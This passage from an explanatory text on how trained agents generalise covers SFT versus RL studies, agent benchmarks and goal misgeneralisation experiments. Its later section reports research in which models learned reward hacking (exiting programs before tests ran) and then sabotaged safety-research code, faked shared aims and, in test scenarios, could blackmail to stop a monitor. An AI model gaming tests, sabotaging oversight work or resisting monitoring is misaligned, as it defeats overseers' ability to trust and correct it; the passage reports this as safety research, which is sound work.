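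Researchers can sometimes exclude a doubtful result because they know how an agent was trained. Fang and colleagues compared their agent with several others on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They disregarded one agent's retail and airline scores because its developers had trained it on an earlier version of the benchmark. They could not make a similar correction for whatever was in the underlying models' pretraining data.

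Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning avoids part of this problem, because pretraining is the same in both cases and any difference in the scores comes from the fine-tuning. Researchers can also change the rules of a familiar task, or build new environments and keep them private, although a model may still detect that it is being tested.

### New rules for cards and street directions

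Chu and colleagues compared how SFT and RL cope with changed rules. In their card game, the model receives four cards and must write a formula that equals 24, using each card's value once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new values.

In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through real streets, recognising landmarks along the way. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and "southwest" as its actions, but in the test it had to choose turns such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. Chu and colleagues also tested the image versions under visual changes, switching from black cards to red ones and from New York to cities around the world.

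Training with each method started from the same 11-billion-parameter model and used the same amount of computation. The table gives success rates in per cent, except in the two rows for new directions, which give the share of individual steps the model chose correctly.

| Change in the test | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| New card values, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
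| New directions, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| New directions, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| New card colour, images | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities, images | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every one, which is the basis for the paper's title. But the gains from RL varied widely, and with new card values the RL-trained model still failed about 85% of the time. Per-step accuracy also makes performance on whole tasks look better than it is, as it did for π0.7's instructions. If errors are independent, 91.8% accuracy per step means completing about 42% of ten-step routes.

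The starting model chose 80.8% of steps correctly with the new directions, so SFT removed an ability the model already had. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) distinguishes such losses from a failure to learn new skills, and notes that many comparisons of SFT and RL mainly measure whether old abilities survive. An engineer who fine-tunes an agent on one company's software should therefore also test it on software it could use before.

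RL also benefited in these experiments from a checking program that told the model whether its answer was right, after which the model could revise it. For the same amount of training computation, RL improved performance on the text card game under new values by only 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking, but by 5.99 points with ten. The policy had therefore partly learned how to use feedback within an episode.

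RL also depended on SFT. Without SFT first, the model wrote long, unstructured answers that the checker could not parse, and all the RL runs on the card game failed. After too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the new rules.

### Is imitation to blame?

After SFT, the model chose only 1.3% of steps correctly with the new directions. Guessing among the few available turns would have done better, so the model was probably still answering with compass directions. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models with the actions "up", "down", "left" and "right", then renamed these actions, for example as the numbers 1 to 4. The puzzles and the effects of the actions stayed the same, and the prompt explained the new names.

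They also built a test in which the prompt told the model to use numbers but the program accepted only the original words. A model could pass only by ignoring its instructions. The table shows the results, in per cent, for one of their two models, Qwen2.5-7B. "Harder puzzle" means a larger grid with two boxes instead of one.

| Training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Harder puzzle | Trick test |
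|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 9 | 0 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 28 | 3 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| RL | 90 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 10 | 0 |

The model trained on answers could still solve the puzzles, scoring 93% on the trick test, but it kept using the old names. The names had never changed in training, so training never required it to use their definitions in the prompt. When Lin and colleagues replaced the names with random words in every training example, the model learned to use the definitions. The robot policies that ignored their instructions in LIBERO-Plus had a similar weakness. Varying the relevant part of the input is the same remedy as domain randomisation.

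Varied prompts did not help the model with harder puzzles, where worked reasoning made more difference. They also did little for the change that Chu and colleagues had made to the card game, which made the jack, queen and king worth 11, 12 and 13. On that version, Qwen's success rate was 6% after SFT on answers and 7% when the training had also varied the card values. It was 86% with worked reasoning, 89% with both worked reasoning and varied values, and 80% with RL. The varied values in training had never gone above 10, so the test also required arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. A model that writes out its steps can probably apply a stated value more easily than one that has to produce the whole formula at once.

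The comparison with RL is less even than the table suggests. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from another model that they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and kept only its correct answers, so SFT was copying a policy that RL had produced. They report no RL run with varied names, and for each method they chose the version of the model that did best on average across the tests. The second model, from the Llama family, solved only 43% of puzzles after RL even with the original names, which makes it a weak baseline. The experiment shows that SFT can generalise to renamed actions, but not that it is generally as good as RL.

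In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of the amount of training data. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on twelve other kinds of task, including science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did worse when it used one correct solution per problem, but RL had used eight attempts per problem. SFT matched RL when it was trained on as many attempts, about 138,000 in total. Around 98,000 of these ended in a wrong answer, but they may have contained useful steps.

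The source of the solutions also mattered. With one solution per problem, solutions from the RL-trained version of the same model worked better than those from a larger model. With the full number of attempts, a mixture of 90% from the RL-trained version and 10% from the larger model generalised better than RL itself. Most of the demonstrations therefore came from a policy that RL had already improved, as in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Engineers can use this method to copy a good policy into another model, but they still need RL to produce that policy.

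Some of the measured differences may also come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model probably gave many answers in a format the scoring program could not read. For an agent, a formatting mistake is as serious as a wrong decision, because a tool can't run a request it can't read. But it needs a different remedy, and a few examples of the right format may be enough.

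Although these experiments used small models and did not test SFT and RL on the same realistic tool-use tasks, they give a better explanation than the slogan. SFT transfers badly when the demonstrations are few, omit the reasoning, or never vary something that will change in use. RL exposes the model to its own attempts, including its mistakes, much as DAgger does for a cloned robot policy.

### Gains inside and outside the trained families

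A broader test than renaming actions is to train an agent on some families of tasks and measure its success on others. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, did this with Claw-Eval, a benchmark of varied office-style tasks that require tools. They chose 20 tasks that their starting model rarely solved and wrote eight variants of each, for a total of 160 training tasks. The variants kept the original's tools, structure and grading but changed details such as names, dates, numbers and documents. They kept the 20 originals for testing, along with 179 other text-only tasks from families not used in training.

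RTI, a method from Chen and colleagues, deals with tasks where ordinary RL learns nothing because every attempt fails. A copy of the model that can read the grading criteria finds the step where an attempt went wrong and rewrites it. Another copy rejects any correction that relies on information the agent could not have had, such as a customer's name that nobody had mentioned. The check matters because a policy can't learn to base its actions on facts it never observes. When Chen and colleagues removed the check in a navigation task with an older model, the success rate fell from 57% to 26%, below the 35% for ordinary RL.

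The table gives the success rates on Claw-Eval for a nine-billion-parameter model.

| | 20 tasks from trained families | 179 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.25 | 54.34 |
| Ordinary RL | 52.50 | 56.56 |
| RTI | 85.00 | 62.92 |

RTI gained 58.75 points inside the trained families and 8.58 outside them. The tasks outside left less room for improvement, so the share of failures removed is a fairer comparison. RTI removed 80% of failures inside the trained families and 19% outside, while ordinary RL removed 36% inside and 5% outside. Ordinary RL's gain outside was 2.2 points, or about four tasks out of 179, which could easily be chance.

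Chen and colleagues argue that the smaller gain outside should not be read as weaker transfer. According to them, some of the other tasks are impossible in the test environment, for example because a web page has changed or the grader rejects correct answers, and RTI has essentially reached the ceiling on the rest. Their own figures contradict the second claim. They also report the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, averaged over k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. For RTI on the other tasks, this average is 70.73%. Since the share for one attempt is 62.92%, the average for two, three and four attempts is

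(4 × 70.73 − 62.92) / 3 = 73.3%.

The share of tasks solved can only rise with more attempts, so the agent solved at least 73% of these tasks within four attempts. Those it solved must therefore be possible, and an agent that solved them every time would score at least 10 points more than RTI did.

By the same calculation, the model solved at least 68% of the other tasks within four attempts before any training. Much of the gain outside the trained families therefore came from more consistent success on tasks the model could already solve sometimes. This consistency is valuable in practice because a customer usually gives an agent one chance, but it is weaker evidence that the agent learned to do new kinds of work.

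Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to better reasoning and checking. In their example from the navigation task, a user asks for a route between two parks and a temple in Taiwan, and the map search returns a temple of the same name in Beijing. The agent trained with ordinary RL noted that this result was probably wrong but planned the route with it anyway. The agent trained with RTI searched again within Taipei and found the right temple. Acting on such doubts would be useful with almost any tool, but one example doesn't establish how often the agent does so. Success rates also don't measure whether unwanted aims carry over to new tasks along with the skill.

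The *RODS* study found a similar pattern in tool use. Fang and colleagues started with 400 training tasks from the BFCL V3 benchmark, in which an agent carries out a series of requests using tools for files, cars, travel or share trading. During training, their system identified tasks on which the agent earned an average reward between 0.20 and 0.85, and a language model wrote new tasks with a similar structure. The system favoured tasks with averages near one half, for the same reason that Rutherford and colleagues favoured levels with a high p(1 − p). The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages. EnvTuning is a rival method that uses the same 400 tasks and gives the agent hints when it fails.

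| | BFCL V3 (trained) | BFCL V4 | τ²-bench | ACEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.5 | 7.1 | 19.5 | 4.2 |
| EnvTuning | 28.4 | 16.5 | 22.2 | 8.8 |
| RODS | 30.9 | 18.0 | 25.0 | 11.2 |

RODS gained 25.4 points on new tasks from BFCL V3, the benchmark used for training, and between 5.5 and 11 points on the other three benchmarks. The agent still failed most tasks on all four. Some of the transfer probably came from learning to write valid tool calls, because the first stage of training rewarded nothing else and the starting model could hardly use tools. RODS beat EnvTuning by about as much on the other benchmarks (1.5 to 2.8 points) as on BFCL V3 (2.5 points), so the agent seems to have learned something more general from the additional tasks than the details of BFCL V3.

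BFCL V3 also contains tasks in which the available tools change. In one generated example, the user asks for a new folder after the harness has removed the tool that creates folders. The agent should recognise that it can't do this, then create the folder when the tool returns. With RODS, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 21% to 59% on tasks with a missing tool, compared with 68% on ordinary ones. The training data included tasks of this kind, so the result shows that an agent can learn to notice a missing tool, but not whether it would have done so without such practice.

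### Games the agent has not played

Video games can test agents on larger changes, because a new game can have different goals, objects and rules. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses the Gemini language model to play three-dimensional games. It takes the screen image and a person's instructions as input and acts through a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind tested it on games left out of its gameplay training, including the Viking survival game ASKA and MineDojo, a research version of Minecraft. It completed more tasks in these games than its predecessor, but still had difficulty with tasks that require many steps.

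It is hard to find an environment that is unfamiliar to a language-model agent. People have written so much about Minecraft, for example, that Gemini had almost certainly learned about its tools and materials before SIMA 2 first played it. The test measured whether the agent could connect that knowledge to the screen and the controls. DeepMind also showed that SIMA 2 could improve in a new game by practising on tasks that Gemini set and scored, but this is further training and should not count as zero-shot success.

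ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives an agent much less prior knowledge to draw on. It consists of small turn-based games made for the benchmark. The agent receives a grid of coloured cells and a set of possible actions, but no rules or stated goal. It has to discover what each action does and what counts as winning, then apply this in later levels. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so an agent that wins only after long trial and error scores poorly. Like DeepMind's earlier tests of AdA, the benchmark measures how quickly a policy adapts while its parameters stay fixed.

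At release, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's revised figures. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. Such a large rise in six months is strong evidence that language models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. It doesn't establish how far this ability extends, because developers can train on games in the same style once a benchmark is public. A new game may then be closer to a new Procgen level than to a new kind of environment. Testing the model on interactive tasks with a very different design would help to settle this.

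On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context (the text and images available to it at each step). During a long game, a harness has to keep some earlier observations and shorten or drop others. If it drops the move that revealed a rule, the model may have to rediscover the rule, and the extra actions lower its score.

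The 37-point difference therefore shows how much the surrounding software can affect an agent's performance, not that the model improved. Comparing the 99.9% with other models' scores on the standard harness would be misleading, since those models might also do better with software designed for them. The 62.7% isn't the model's true ability either, because the standard harness is also a design choice. Performance in a new environment depends on the combination of model and harness, so a company that puts the same model in its own software can't assume that either score will apply.

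## What happens when the skill transfers but the goal does not?

A policy can keep its skills in a new environment but use them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated world full of obstacles. The order changed in every episode, but a partner bot often showed the way, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that bot competently and received repeated penalties. It scored far worse than a policy that moves at random, even though its observations included its past rewards, which gave it enough information to notice the mistake.

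The agent lost its skill when its view was upside down. Its behaviour with the misleading bot was an example of what *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls goal misgeneralisation. In such cases, the policy still acts capably but earns a low reward because it appears to optimise something other than the reward used in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a more accurate world model would probably help a policy that acts incompetently, but could make a policy with a wrong goal pursue it more effectively.

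A badly specified reward is a different problem. If designers reward a delivery robot for every trip, the robot may earn a high reward by making trips without parcels. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct, but the policy scores poorly by that reward once the environment changes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can happen together when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the policy then generalises badly from it.

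### The moved coin

Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, the game that Cobbe and colleagues had built to measure memorisation. They trained agents on 100,000 levels, far more than Cobbe and colleagues' deeper network had needed to play new levels well. As in the original game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so an agent could earn as much reward by learning to go right as by learning to get the coin. For the test, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

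The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and a larger share reduced it further. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where agents had to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner, they kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

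### Keys and chests

In another maze, agents collect keys and use each one to open a chest. Only chests earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Some also spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

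Suppose a training maze has 5 keys and 10 chests. Every key can open a chest, so the number of keys collected determines the most the agent can earn. In a test maze with 10 keys and 5 chests, the last 5 keys have no chests to open and take time to collect. Collecting keys was a sensible step towards opening chests in training, and the agents kept collecting them after extra keys had stopped being useful.

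### Why training does not settle the goal

If two goals lead to the same actions in every training level, they also lead to the same rewards, so the reward does not favour the intended goal over the other.

Shah and colleagues work through a small case in which an assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. It gives each flight the score

a × price + b × stops + c × night,

where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight, and books the flight with the highest score. The customer's true weights are a = −1, b = −5 and c = −3, so she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The assistant learns the weights 1, −5 and 2 instead. The first three flights below come from one of the training examples, and the last two are a new choice added here for illustration.

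| Flight | Score with true weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training: non-stop, night, price 7 | −10 | 9 |
| Training: one stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| Training: one stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, day, price 3 | −3 | 3 |
| New: non-stop, night, price 9 | −12 | 11 |

In training, both sets of weights lead to the first flight being chosen, because avoiding stops outweighs everything else. When both flights are non-stop, the assistant books the expensive night flight, which is the opposite of what the customer wants.

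The same ambiguity affects training with human feedback. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that an agent may learn to predict what its evaluators will approve rather than to be honest, even if the evaluators made no mistakes during training. The two goals lead to different answers only on questions that the evaluators would get wrong.

When rewards don't decide between two goals, the choice depends on which one the network and the training algorithm pick up more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect learned goals to use simpler features than the intended goal or to offer more frequent success, as keys do compared with chests. It is harder to predict which features are simpler. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than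 shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also trained agents with convolutional networks to find objects in mazes, but shape generally mattered more than colour in their experiments, so neither result is a general rule.

### What the test score hides

A test on new levels with the coin in its usual place can't distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of running to the right. Even a test with the coin moved gives a misleading score, because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent could have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points by avoiding monsters and lava better. When the researchers watched it play, it ran straight past the coin.

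A better test removes the goal and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's reward stayed almost the same. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it would have, so some of the agents may have been weakly attracted to it. Langosco and colleagues also counted levels in which the agent died or got stuck separately from levels in which it passed the coin and reached the end, because a single success rate would not distinguish a loss of skill from a wrong goal.

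Looking inside the agent can mislead too. The algorithm used here trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest at the end wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. This suggested that the agent had learned to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. It kept running right and went through all 114 times it got there, even though the critic predicted more reward just before the wall, so the actor and the critic had learned different wrong goals.

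A policy that people can read is easier to check. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy on a small grid where the goal was always in the top right-hand corner. Anyone reading the tree could see that the policy could solve that grid but had not learned to find the goal in general. A tree with a few branches is far simpler than the networks in most robots and language models, so the example offers little help with checking those.

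### Making the two goals come apart in training

The most direct remedy is to train the agent in situations where the intended goal and the wrong one call for different actions. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each CoinRun level, and the trained agent could find coins anywhere. But this requires someone to know which features to vary, and Shah and colleagues list some that stay fixed throughout almost any training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war.

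Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured what share of training levels must distinguish the right goal from the wrong one for agents to learn the right one. Agents trained by domain randomisation needed about 10% in a maze with cheese usually in the corner and in a version of keys and chests. They needed about 1% in a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish.

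Their first theorem explains why rare situations may have no effect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels distinguish the goals. A policy with the wrong goal can be perfect on all the other levels, in which case its average return is at most α below the best possible. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this policy. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training. If 90% of the levels it meets after training distinguish the goals, and it loses 0.8 on each, its average loss on those it meets is at least 0.72, and exactly 0.72 if it loses nothing on the rest.

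Minimising the maximum regret removes this loophole, because a level counts in full however rare it is. Their second theorem assumes that the policy can observe the whole level. Some policy then has zero regret on every level, so a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible has regret of at most ε on any level. With ε = 0.02, its average regret in use is at most 0.02 for any mix of levels. If the policy can't observe the whole level, the bound must also include the regret that no policy could avoid.

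Actual training methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested PLR, which replays levels with high estimated regret, and ACCEL, which also edits them. When 1% of levels in the corner maze distinguished the goals, both methods produced agents that looked for the cheese, while domain randomisation did not. ACCEL with exact regret values succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, the smallest positive share they tested.

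The remedy failed in two ways. When no training level distinguished the goals and ACCEL's edits could not create one, ACCEL had no such levels to amplify. Allowing edits that could move the cheese out of the corner solved this. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than plain domain randomisation. The estimate, which is similar to MaxMC, relies on the best return achieved so far on the level. In levels with few chests, agents rarely opened many of them by chance, so the estimated regret was too low where the agents were going wrong.

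The method also depends on a correct reward in the rare levels. If the designers never thought about cheese outside the corner, their reward for such levels may be wrong, and minimising regret would then train the policy to maximise that wrong reward.

### When reward hacking spreads

Language models can learn something broader than the behaviour that training rewards. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is specified instead of doing the task. Learning to do this can also affect how a model behaves in situations where that flaw is absent.

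Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in specially written documents or in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that allowed these cheats, taken from Anthropic's own training. One cheat was to end the program before the tests could run, so that it appeared to pass.

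As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

When the researchers prevented the model from cheating, its misconduct did not spread to other behaviour. Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission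 is following instructions, so training no longer strengthens a general tendency to act against people's wishes.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) had reported some misaligned behaviour in OpenAI models that learned to hack rewards. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this spread from cheating to other misconduct in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. To measure misconduct, they combined scores from simulated conversations with scores from two scenarios, one in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one in which it could frame a colleague. The combined scores rose when the model learned to cheat and stayed level in runs where it did not. With inoculation prompting, scores were about the same as for models that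 had never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny also tried to protect the model in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when questioners argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance of all four runs with them scoring higher than all five without them would be 1 in 126. The experiment covers one model and one set of tasks, but it shows that a model's answers about cheating can be a poor guide to what it will learn from cheating.

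The evidence on inoculation prompting is also mixed. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested, according to Jose and Stastny. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculation prompting and two other remedies can appear to work even though the misconduct returns under certain triggers. Finding no misconduct on ordinary test prompts is therefore not enough to show that a remedy has worked.

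In 2026, AI agents being tested also acted outside their authorised scope on real computer systems. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether the cause was a misgeneralised goal, a badly specified task or something else.

### Is "goal" the right word?

A sceptic could object that none of these agents has a goal in the ordinary sense. On this view, the CoinRun network has learned to press "right" in response to certain patterns of pixels, and calling this a goal adds only a suggestion of desire. The experiments partly support this objection. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor's behaviour did not match the critic's value estimates, and Brown and Young found that their agents' choices depended heavily on which visual features were most noticeable.

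Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a policy has a goal if it behaves as if it were solving some task well, whether or not it desires anything or represents the goal internally. Describing a policy as having a particular goal is then useful if the description predicts what the policy will do next. For example, "go right" correctly predicted that the agent would run through the wall, while "go to the wall" did not.

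Brown and Young tested the idea on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach one or two kinds of object, then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. With 24 objects there were 276 pairs, many of them including colours or shapes the agent had never encountered. Nothing in training required the choices to be consistent. For each agent, the researchers gave every object a single score, and predicted that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

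1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions matched the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, where guessing would get about half right. Such scores could not fit the choices of an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

They could also predict preferences from an agent's training history alone. They used a larger set of 298 agents to build a model that tracks how much value an agent attaches to each colour and shape during training. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it also made good predictions for agents that had then trained on a second. Those agents often kept some attraction to features of their first object, which an engineer looking only at the latest stage of training would not have expected.

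A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the scores describe attraction to features rather than a goal. Both descriptions are equally good for predicting which object an agent will approach, but saying that the agent has a goal may also lead people to expect it to make long plans or resist attempts to change it. Choices between two objects in a small maze don't test for either behaviour.
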